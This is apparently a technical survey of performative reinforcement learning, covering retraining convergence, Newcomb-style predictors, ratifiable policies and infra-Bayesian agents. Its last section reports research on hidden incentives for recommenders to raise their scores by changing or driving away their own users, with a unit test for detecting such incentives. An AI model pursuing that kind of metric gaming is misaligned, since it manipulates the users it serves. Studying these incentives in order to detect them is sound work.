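$$\pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, M_{\pi_t})$$

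If this process settles, it settles on a stable policy, but it may never settle. In the version of the crossroads where $p = 1 - x$ and $x$ is the probability of picking $a$, an agent that always picks $a$ makes $b$ the better action. After retraining, it always picks $b$, which makes $a$ better. The policy alternates forever and the agent reaches Bad every time, although choosing between $a$ and $b$ by a coin flip would be both stable and optimal, with a return of 2.37.

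Retraining can also settle on the wrong policy. Suppose instead that the environment favours whatever the agent does, with $p = 0.3 + 0.6x$. Always picking $a$ and always picking $b$ are then both stable, but the first returns 4.26 and the second only 3.32. If the first policy deployed picks $a$ less than a third of the time, retraining leads to always picking $b$ and stays there.

Mandal and colleagues make retraining converge by subtracting a penalty from the return. The penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^2$, where $d(s,a)$ is the average discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It favours policies that spread their choices, so a small change in the environment leads to a small change in the policy. Otherwise, a tiny change in rewards can switch the best policy from always taking one action to always taking another.

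The effect is easy to calculate in the one-state example if only the first reward counts. Retraining then replaces $\theta$ with $\tfrac12 - (\varepsilon/\lambda)\,\theta$, or with 0 if that number is negative. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Stable $\theta$ | Average reward there | Does retraining reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.522 | No, it ends up alternating between 0 and 0.5 |
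| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.525 | No, it alternates between $\theta$ and $0.5 - \theta$ |
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.522 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.455 | 0.508 | Yes |

Retraining converges only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, so a stronger reaction needs a heavier penalty. But a heavy penalty pushes the policy towards choosing each action with equal probability, regardless of the rewards. The penalty improves on the unpenalised stable policy in this example only because the optimal policy happens to randomise.

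### What the convergence theorem requires

The general theorem has the same form. It assumes that the environment's reaction is limited. If two policies differ by a small amount, measured by their values of $d$, the rewards may differ by at most $\varepsilon_r$ times that amount and the transition probabilities by at most $\varepsilon_p$ times that amount. Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised return if

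$$\lambda > \frac{12\,|S|^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5|S|\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. Convergence is fast once the condition holds. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda$ at twice this minimum, 31 rounds bring the policy's $d$ within 0.01 of the stable one.

The condition requires a very large $\lambda$, about 2 million with 10 states, $\gamma = 0.9$, and both sensitivities equal to 0.01. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the return can't exceed 10. With four actions per state, the penalty would be at least 2.5 million, so training would push the agent almost entirely toward spreading its choices. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the required penalty grows with the environment's reaction than for how large the penalty should be in practice.

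In Mandal and colleagues' experiment, a much smaller penalty was enough. A learner steers a figure across a grid to a goal, and follower agents can override its moves. Most cells subtract 0.01 from the reward, the worst subtract 0.5, and each override subtracts 0.05 from the follower's reward. The followers adjust to every new policy, so to the learner they are part of the environment. A parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply they respond. They randomize between actions when $\beta$ is low, but at high values they nearly always take the action that looks better, so a small change in the learner's policy can reverse their choice.

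With $\lambda = 1$, retraining did not settle within 1,000 rounds when $\beta$ was 200. With $\beta = 10$, it settled only if $\lambda$ was large enough, and higher values made it settle faster. When the researchers took one improvement step per round instead of retraining fully, the policy settled with small steps and diverged with large ones. These results match the theory, but the researchers mainly measured how far the policy moved between rounds, so the results don't show how much the penalty reduced return.

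A stable policy found this way is also close to optimal if the reaction is weak. Mandal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\lambda$, the shortfall tends to zero as $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ do. The constants are again large, and their bound includes a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-14/3}$, which is about 46,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

For forecasts, Anagnostides and colleagues show that when the reaction is too strong for retraining, a cleverer algorithm is also unlikely to find stable models in general. Retraining converges if the ratio of the reaction's strength to the curvature of the loss, which is $\varepsilon/\lambda$ in the one-state example, is below 1. When the ratio is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The difficulty comes from having many parameters.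 With only one, we can solve for the stable point directly, as in the first row of the table above. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn against simply adding more regularisation, since it can remove the equilibria that were worth finding.

### When the environment takes time to adjust

In the models so far, the environment reacts to each new policy at once, but users of a website change their habits gradually. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) makes each environment depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. If the operator keeps the same policy, the environment approaches a limit. A policy is stable if it is the best policy for the limit it leads to.

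A slow reaction makes the worse policy in the one-state example more tempting, because a short trial would favour it. Suppose the rewards depend on a running value of $\theta$ that moves 15% of the way towards the agent's current $\theta$ in each round. An agent at $\theta = \tfrac14$ that switches to always playing $b$ earns 0.543 in the first round, 0.536 in the second and 0.531 in the third. Its reward drops below the old 0.525 only in the fifth round, and its average since the switch stays above 0.525 for eight rounds.

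Rank and colleagues compare three ways to retrain:

- Repeated retraining updates the policy after every round.
- Delayed repeated retraining keeps each policy for $k$ rounds and then trains on data from the last one, when the environment has had time to adjust.
- Mixed delayed repeated retraining also waits $k$ rounds, but trains on data from all of them and gives later rounds more weight.

In the mixed method, each round contributes $v$ times as many samples as the one before. With $k = 3$ and $v = 1.1$, the rounds contribute 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. With $v = 2$, they contribute 14%, 29% and 57%. Older data are less accurate, but they are still informative if the environment changes slowly, and a larger sample reduces noise.

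Waiting also weakens the condition on $\lambda$. For retraining after every round, the required penalty depends on how strongly the environment depends on its own past. For the delayed methods, the required penalty shrinks as the environment's reaction to the policy weakens, so they need less regularisation when the environment depends strongly on its past but reacts weakly to the policy. However, they may need more rounds, because most rounds don't produce a new policy.

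In a version of the grid world with a slowly adapting follower, the mixed method settled fastest on average over 20 runs, both when the follower moved halfway to its new response in each round and when it moved 15% of the way. Rank and colleagues measured each policy's distance from the average of the last ten policies in the same run, so a method that settled quickly on a poor policy would also do well on this measure.

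### Searching for the optimal policy

Retraining ignores how the environment will react to the next policy. Chen and Huang published the first algorithm with a proof that it efficiently finds a performatively optimal policy instead of a stable one. The idea is to compare policies only in the environments they produce themselves. Each round goes as follows:

1. Choose a random direction $u$ in which to change the current policy $\pi$.
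2. Deploy $\pi + \delta u$ and measure its return in the environment it produces. Do the same for $\pi - \delta u$.
3. Repeat this for $N$ random directions, and estimate the gradient of the return by
$$\hat g = \frac{|S|(|A|-1)}{2N\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[J(\pi + \delta u_i, M_{\pi + \delta u_i}) - J(\pi - \delta u_i, M_{\pi - \delta u_i})\big]\, u_i$$
4. Find the allowed policy that this gradient favours most, and move a small part of the way towards it. Every action keeps at least a small minimum probability.

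In the one-state example, suppose $\theta = 0.1$. Data from this policy show a reward of 0.52 for $b$ and 0.48 for $a$, so retraining lowers $\theta$. The new method would instead test nearby policies such as 0.15 and 0.05, whose average rewards are 0.521 and 0.509, and raise $\theta$ towards the optimum.

The method doesn't need to know how the environment reacts, but the proof relies on strict conditions. The reaction must be limited and smooth, which excludes environments that change abruptly at a threshold. Every policy must visit every state often enough. The return also includes a bonus of weight $\lambda$ for randomness, and this bonus must outweigh the environment's reaction. If it does, any policy that no small change can improve is optimal for the return with the bonus.

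When only the rewards react, a large enough $\lambda$ always meets the last condition. When the transitions react too, there may be no $\lambda$ that meets it, because raising $\lambda$ also increases the transition term in Chen and Huang's formula. With 10 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, no value of $\lambda$ is large enough unless $\varepsilon_p$ is below about one in a million, even if the agent visits all states equally often. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in a simulation the algorithm did better than repeated retraining both with and without the bonus. But for environments that react noticeably, the evidence for the algorithm comes from that simulation rather than the theorem.

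The number of policy evaluations grows roughly with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error requires at least 16 times as many. This is acceptable in a simulation, but on a real platform each evaluation means giving people a slightly different policy and waiting for them to adapt.

### Mixtures of policies

Another way to avoid the trouble with retraining is to have the learner draw a model at random from a collection instead of looking for a single stable policy. Farina and Perdomo (2026) take this approach in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, starting from a forecasting problem with no stable model. The forecast is a number between 0 and 1, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, each as wrong as possible.

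A mixture of two forecasts solves this problem. If the learner forecasts exactly 0.5 half the time and a number just above 0.5 the other half, the outcomes are 1 and 0 equally often, and the average loss is about 0.25. The mixture is stable in the sense that no single forecast would have done better on those outcomes.

Farina and Perdomo prove that such mixtures always exist and are easy to find, however the outcomes react. The learner only needs a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A mixture that draws at random from all the models the algorithm has used so far is then approximately stable. The result holds even when outcomes react abruptly, which matters because real decisions often involve cut-offs. Public schools, for example, often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level.

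In September 2026, Mandal showed that this result carries over only partly to reinforcement learning. The agent draws a policy $\pi$ from a mixture $m$ at the start of each episode, and the environment reacts to the policy drawn. Drawing from a mixture therefore differs from using a single policy that randomises its actions. In the one-state example, an agent that draws "always $a$" in a quarter of episodes and "always $b$" in the rest earns 0.45 on average, compared with 0.525 for a single policy with $\theta = \tfrac14$.

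The mixture is globally stable if no single policy $\pi'$ would do better across the environments that the mixture produces. The global gap measures how far it falls short:

$$\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim m}\big[J(\pi', M_\pi) - J(\pi, M_\pi)\big]$$

Local stability is a weaker requirement. It holds when the agent could not gain by changing its actions in the states it already visits, leaving aside how those changes would affect which states it visits. For a single policy, this means that no small change would improve the return in the current environment.

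Mandal proves that the agent can reach local stability without any assumption about the environment's reaction. In each state, the algorithm shifts probability towards actions that did well:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\eta\, w_t(s)\, Q_t(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy, $w_t(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in $s$, and $\eta$ is a step size. The output is an equal mixture of all the policies used. After $T$ rounds, the local gap is at most $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S| \ln |A|}{2T}}$. With 10 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible return is 10, and about 69,000 rounds guarantee a gap below 1.

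### Why global stability can be out of reach

Mandal's counterexample is a chain of $H$ stages. At each stage the agent chooses between a safe action and one that may end the episode with no reward. An agent that survives all the stages earns a reward of 1 at every later step. The environment has two versions that differ in which action is safe, and it always switches to the one where the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

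Suppose there are ten stages and the risky action succeeds half the time. An agent that flips a fair coin at every stage survives each one with probability 0.75, and all ten with probability 0.056. A mixture of two nearly even policies, one slightly favouring the first action and the other the second, can make both versions of the environment occur equally often. Switching to the first action at a single stage raises the probability of surviving that stage from 0.75 to 1 in one version and lowers it to 0.5 in the other. The gain and loss cancel, so the mixture is locally stable in the limit as both policies approach a fair coin flip.

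Switching to the first action at all ten stages, however, raises the average chance of survival from 0.056 to about 0.5, because that policy always survives in one version and almost never in the other. The mixture is therefore far from globally stable. Mandal proves that every other mixture also has a global gap. In this example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap is at least 0.22, while certain survival would earn 3.49.

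However, the better policy is better only if the environment doesn't react to it. Once the agent deploys it, the environment becomes the version in which the first action is risky, and the chance of survival falls to one in a thousand. Flipping a coin is performatively optimal here. At each stage, the product of the survival chances in the two versions is highest when the policy chooses both actions with equal probability, so no policy can have a worst-case chance of survival above $0.75^{10}$. A large global gap means that a learner which ignores the reaction would change its policy, but not that the change would help.

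Global stability becomes possible, up to an error, if the transition models stay within a limited range. Mandal assumes that for every policy, state and action, the transition probabilities differ from those of some reference model by a total of at most $\varepsilon_P$. They may jump abruptly within this range, and the rewards may react in any way. The same algorithm without the weight $w_t(s)$ then reaches a global gap of at most

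$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln |A|}{2T}} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

Only the first term shrinks with more rounds. A separate result gives a lower bound of $\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{8(1-\gamma)}$ for any algorithm that learns from the episodes of its deployed policies. Both bounds are proportional to $\varepsilon_P$, but they depend on $\gamma$ very differently. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, the upper bound is 9 and the lower bound is 0.011. Since the return can't exceed 10, the upper bound guarantees almost nothing here.

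The lower limit also applies only when the learner has at most $K/(24\varepsilon_P^2)$ episodes, where $K$ is the number of actions. In this case, with 20 actions, that is about 8,300 episodes. For a learner with unlimited data, the chain example gives a weaker limit, proportional to $\varepsilon_P^2$. With two stages, this limit is about 0.00005. So some error is unavoidable, but its size remains largely unknown. It is also unknown whether a single algorithm can achieve both the local and the global guarantee.

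With several learners, the local guarantee still needs no assumptions, but global stability becomes harder to achieve. Mandal turns the chain into a game in which a second player picks the version, and the same gap appears even though the rules never change. There are positive results for potential games, in which one shared function tracks how each player's return changes when only that player switches policy. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) proves that learners who improve their policies separately can still converge in these games when the environment reacts to them.

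### Do agents trained on a fixed world misjudge one that adapts?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that these problems will grow as AI systems become more capable. Most AI training treats the world as a fixed source of data, but people, institutions and other programs adapt to any deployed system. They call the resulting change endogenous non-stationarity. The train-test-deploy gap is their term for the difference between a policy's performance on historical data and its performance after deployment. In the one-state example, an agent that switches from $\theta = \tfrac14$ to always playing $b$ expects 0.55 but gets 0.50, a gap of 0.05.

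Their central claim is that optimising alone against such a world is "self-undermining". Formally, this means that the change which most improves performance on historical data makes performance after deployment worse:

$$\nabla J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

In the one-state example, this happens only when $\theta$ is between 0 and $\tfrac14$. In that range, playing $a$ less often looks better judged by the data, but playing it more often raises the true return. Above $\tfrac14$, playing it less often is better by both measures. An agent that starts by always playing $a$ and retrains raises its average reward from 0.30 to 0.50.

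Trivedi and colleagues prove that a policy is self-undermining if the other actors' adaptations harm it and are strong enough to outweigh the direct benefit of the change. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that adaptations are usually harmful or strong, which is most of what is in dispute. Adaptations can also help. Perdomo and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 without any reaction and rises by a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. A forecast of 0.75 is then stable, because the true chance is also 0.75. The optimal forecast is 0.83. It overstates the true chance, which is then 0.77, but it makes the coin easier to predict. Even with the stable forecast, the reaction lowers the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.188.

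Several of the real cases that Trivedi and colleagues cite also harm someone other than the system's owner. People who habitually use satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, so they depend on the product more. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without any agreement hurt customers but raise profits. These cases show that deployed systems change the world around them, sometimes for the worse, but not that the systems become less successful at their own objectives. The case for cooperation is stronger if it rests on these harms, because a performatively optimal policy maximises only the learner's reward and may be bad for everyone else.

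The theorems do support part of the argument. Historical data can't show how people will respond to a policy that no one has deployed, and an agent that relies on such data may abandon the best policy for a worse one. Retraining can also settle on the worse of two stable policies, as happens at the crossroads, where the environment favours whatever the agent does. Trivedi and colleagues call this equilibrium selection risk and warn that habits and infrastructure can make a bad equilibrium hard to leave.

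But the theorems don't show that a single optimiser must fail. If the reaction is weak, a stable policy is close to optimal. If the reaction is smooth and mild enough, Chen and Huang's method finds the optimal policy for its objective without cooperating with anyone or modelling their responses. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable systems to provoke stronger and more abrupt reactions that would violate these conditions. This is plausible, but their paper doesn't measure it. They also object that a system which steers people through prediction and experiment lacks legitimacy, however well it performs. Results about returns can't settle that objection, because it is about who should decide.

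Their most practical proposal is to test AI systems against counterparties that adapt. This follows from the definitions, since a policy's true return is its return in the environment it produces. The test's designers have to choose who adapts, how, and for how long. In the slowly adjusting version of the one-state example, a test would need to run for at least nine rounds before the average reward showed that leaving the optimal policy was a mistake.

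## When the environment predicts the policy

The users and drivers in the previous section react to a policy after it has been in use for a while. Someone who knows an agent well enough can also predict what it will do and act on the prediction before the agent moves. Philosophers have discussed such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he named after the physicist William Newcomb.

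In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. But agents who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million, while those who take both usually get $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that two standard principles conflict here. The principle of dominance supports taking both boxes, while expected utility maximization supports taking one if we compute expected utility from the probability of each prediction given the choice.

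### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues turned the puzzle into a learning problem. In their Newcomblike decision process, rewards and transitions can depend on both the agent's action and how likely the agent was to choose it. The learners here update after every action, and the predictor bases its predictions on their current policy, whereas Mandal and colleagues' learner retrains between deployments.

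In their version of Newcomb's problem there is one state, and only the immediate reward counts. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. If the agent takes one box with probability $x$, the opaque box is full with probability $x$. One box then pays $10x$ on average, two boxes pay $5 + 10x$, and the policy as a whole earns $5 + 5x$:

| Probability of taking one box | One box pays | Two boxes pay | Average reward |
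|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

This predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not which action the agent will draw. In most philosophical versions, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP can describe that case. With 90% accuracy, taking one box gives an average reward of 9 and taking both gives 6, whatever the policy, so a standard learner finds the better choice by trial and error. This may be why *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) found that unmodified reinforcement learning reached the expected-utility solution.

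### Ratifiable policies

Let $q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, in an environment that responds to $\pi$ throughout. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best by this measure:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(s,a) = \max_{a'} q_\pi(s,a')$$

An agent with a ratifiable policy has no reason to leave it, so the policy is also performatively stable. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions, according to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990).

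Always taking one box is the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but it is not ratifiable, because an agent that follows it could get 15 instead of 10 by taking both boxes. The only ratifiable policy is always taking two boxes, which earns 5.

In a second puzzle, Death in Damascus, only a policy that randomises is ratifiable. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and has chosen the city by predicting the agent's policy. In Bell and colleagues' asymmetric version, the agent's reward is 10 for escaping Death, 0 for meeting Death in Damascus, and 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability $y$, Death goes there with the same probability, so the expected reward is $10 - 5y$ in Aleppo and $10y$ in Damascus. Always choosing the same city is not ratifiable, because the agent gets 5 in Aleppo or 0 in Damascus and would get 10 by switching. The two cities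 have the same expected reward only at $y = \tfrac23$, where it is about 6.67. This policy is ratifiable and also has the highest average reward.

### What a learner does in the two puzzles

A value-based learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy learner tries another action with small probability $\varepsilon$. A softmax learner chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a temperature. Both usually explore less over time, as $\varepsilon$ or $\beta$ falls.

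Suppose a softmax learner starts Newcomb's problem equally likely to take one box or two. Taking one box pays 5 on average and taking two pays 10, so the learner starts taking two boxes more often. The opaque box is then empty more often, which lowers the average payment for both choices, but taking two boxes still pays 5 more. The learner ends up always taking two boxes and getting 5, when it could get 10 by always taking one.

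In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner cannot settle, because at any given time it nearly always chooses the same city and so never mixes the two in the right proportion. While it mostly goes to Aleppo, it gets 5 there and about 10 on its occasional experiments in Damascus. Once these experiments raise its estimate for Damascus above 5, it moves there, meets Death, gets about 0, and soon returns to Aleppo. If it estimates each city's value by averaging all past rewards there, its stays in Damascus are short, and its average reward tends to 5 as experiments become rarer.

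Outdated estimates can also help. Suppose an ε-greedy learner starts Newcomb's problem by taking one box. When it explores by taking two boxes, it gets about 15, so its estimate for two boxes eventually rises above 10 and it switches. Two boxes then pay about 5, the estimate falls below 10, and the learner goes back to one box. Its policy never converges, but it takes one box almost all the time and earns nearly 10.

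### If the policy converges, it is ratifiable

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, and that the learner eventually stops taking actions that look worse than others.

To see why, suppose the policy settles on a mixture that includes an inferior action. The environment then responds to a nearly constant policy, so the estimates approach the true values for that policy. The learner therefore stops taking the inferior action, which contradicts the assumption that the policy settled on it. If the learner keeps experimenting, it also finds any better action that the policy leaves out. Without enough experiments, the theorem guarantees only that all the actions the learner still takes are equally good. An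 agent that has never taken both boxes can therefore keep taking only one forever.

A ratifiable limit can be far worse than the optimum. In another of the paper's examples, the reward is $1 - 100(x - \tfrac12)^2$ for the first action and $-100(x - \tfrac12)^2$ for the second, where $x$ is the policy's probability of taking the first action. The best policy has $x = 0.505$ and an expected reward of about 0.50. The first action's reward is always higher by 1, so the only ratifiable policy always takes it and gets a reward of −24.

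### When learning never settles

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. Bell and colleagues expect such continuity in many real environments, because anyone who estimates an agent's action probabilities from samples of its behaviour will change their reaction gradually as those probabilities change. But the learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy.

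In the Repellor Problem, a softmax learner's policy provably, with probability 1, fails to converge if the temperature falls and the learner keeps exploring. The problem has three actions arranged in a circle, and each action's reward rises with the probability of the next action. When all three probabilities are above one quarter, there is also a bonus that is larger for actions the agent takes more often. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but near it the bonus rewards the agent for favouring whichever action it already favours slightly. Further away the bonus disappears, and the agent keeps shifting towards the best action, which changes around the circle as the policy changes.

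In simulations of asymmetric Death in Damascus, softmax learners found the two-thirds mixture when the temperature fell slowly. Bell and colleagues set the temperature $\beta$ after $n$ steps to $n^{-\alpha}$ and ran at least 20,000 simulations for each value of $\alpha$. The probability of convergence had a clear kink at $\alpha = 0.5$. A likely reason is that choosing Aleppo twice as often as Damascus requires the estimated values of the two choices to differ by $0.69\beta$. The random error in an average shrinks like $n^{-0.5}$, so if the temperature falls faster than that, random error determines which city the agent chooses.

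Bell and colleagues also tested a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent plays with the agent's own probabilities, a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. Neither softmax nor ε-greedy learners appeared to settle. The ε-greedy learners moved from one action to the next in longer and longer cycles, so even the share of games in which they played "rock" did not converge. The researchers conjecture that convergence is impossible here but have not proved it.

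In this game, an agent does better by failing to converge. The only ratifiable policy plays all three actions equally often and averages −3. An agent that always plays rock draws every game and gets 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an ε-greedy agent nearly always repeats one action and averages about −0.09 while it cycles.

### Drivers who know that the car will stop

People learn to anticipate machines, though no predictor is perfect. Bell and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so driving carefully makes journeys somewhat longer and prevents many accidents. If the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Journeys take longer than they did on careful days in the experiment, and some of the safety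 benefit disappears.

Something like this seems to have happened with Waymo's driverless taxis. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even without the right of way, because she knows the Waymo will wait. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the once deferential cars had become impatient and bent traffic laws. In an extract of that article on Human Progress, Chris Ludwick of Waymo says the cars had to drive more assertively for the company to expand in San Francisco. These are anecdotes, but there is similar evidence from experiments. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, concludes that people will exploit a robot they expect to cooperate no matter what.

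Most of a car's surroundings still respond only to its actions, and Bell and colleagues think that most real problems are only partly Newcomblike. They don't treat other drivers as players in a game because game theory usually assumes that players respond optimally, whereas real drivers use simplified ideas about the car and reason badly about rare crashes.

### Valuing whole policies

The learner could compare policies instead of actions. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box 60% of the time earns 8 and taking it 40% of the time earns 7, so a learner that tests both policies will shift toward taking one box more often. Chen and Huang's algorithm compares policies this way, and Ha's population-based method would too if the predictor responded to each candidate policy.

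Adjusting the policy directly is not enough, however. The usual policy-gradient formula multiplies each action's value by the change in its probability. In Newcomb's problem, this gives $10x - (5 + 10x) = -5$, which favours taking two boxes, even though the average reward, $5 + 5x$, rises by 5 per unit of $x$. The formula leaves out the policy's effect on the contents of the box, which would add 10 to the gradient. The blogger faabian explains that extra terms can restore this effect, but they require derivatives of the environment's response, which are rarely available.

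Bell and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the return of an entire policy, but they don't know how practical this would be. A policy has far more possible settings than a state has actions, and each test has to wait until other people have adapted, as with Chen and Huang's method.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who defend taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem may still grant that a rational person should cultivate a disposition to take one box before the problem arises. They maintain that taking two is rational once it has arisen. An engineer who chooses a policy before deployment is choosing a disposition, so both camps can recommend a policy that takes one box.

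### An infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that evaluates whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. A Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and judge each policy by the worst of them:

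$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{(\lambda, \mu, b) \in \Psi(\pi)} \big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big)$$

Here $\Psi(\pi)$ is the set of hypotheses, which may depend on the policy, and $f$ is the return. Each hypothesis has a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a weight $\lambda$, and an offset $b$. The offset keeps the value of possibilities that observations have ruled out, so that later choices stay consistent with the original plan. The program handles only single-state problems and compares a finite list of candidate policies.

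In the Newcomb test, the opaque box held 10 or nothing, the transparent box held 1, and the predictor's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. Taking only the opaque box is better when accuracy exceeds 55%, and the agent chose correctly above and below that threshold. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game. But in the Newcomb test, the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Without uncertainty about the environment, a policy's worst-case value is the same as its average payoff, and any agent that compared whole policies would have made the same choice.

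The case for learning comes from theory. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a hypothesis in which the state records the policy that the predictor expects. The hypothesis gives no weight to outcomes in which the agent contradicts the prediction, such as taking both boxes when the opaque one is full. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, an agent that considers this hypothesis has to converge to taking one box to keep its regret low.

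The method fails if both boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor fills the second box only when it predicts that the agent, seeing that box full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that would take both boxes in that case never sees the second one full, so it gets no evidence of how much money its policy loses. If the predictor sometimes fills the second box by mistake, the agent can learn the best policy over enough repetitions.

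Aryal and colleagues did test learning, but without a predictor. Their agent chose between two arms that paid 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better arm could also cost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a fixed one:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
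| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. An agent loses that much by pulling the worse arm 99 times, so the infra-Bayesian agent's caution kept it away from the better arm for almost the whole run.

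## Recommenders that gain by changing their own users

People's reactions to a policy can also raise its reward. A recommender, a program that chooses which articles or posts a user sees, can increase its reward by changing its users instead of serving them better.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing who uses the service or what each reader likes. Suppose it predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for half its readers and 50% of the time for the other half, whose tastes are more varied. Its overall accuracy is 70%. Learning to predict the varied readers' clicks correctly 60% of the time would raise this to 75%. Driving away half of those readers would raise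 it to about 77%, without improving its predictions for anyone.

Such shifts can be harmless or even the whole point. A system that warns drivers of a collision changes its own data whenever a driver brakes in time. The news recommender is different because its designer wanted better predictions of the existing readers, but the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two ways of improving it. (Which changes in people's tastes would be good ones is a separate problem, about defining the goal.)

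### Incentives that stay hidden until the algorithm changes

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the performance measure. It is hidden if the learner would not adopt that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a classifier would score better if it memorised the test questions, but this incentive is hidden because the classifier never sees them during training.

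Making the learner myopic, with a discount factor of 0, can hide the incentive to change users. Changing users increases only later rewards, and a myopic learner optimizes only the current one. But the incentive is still there, and changing the learning algorithm can reveal it even if the performance measure stays the same.

To check for this, Krueger and colleagues built a "unit test", a problem so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should act on it. It is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous move:

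| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation stands for investing in a better environment, which a myopic agent isn't supposed to do. The agent passes the test if it defects, even though this gives it less reward in the long run.

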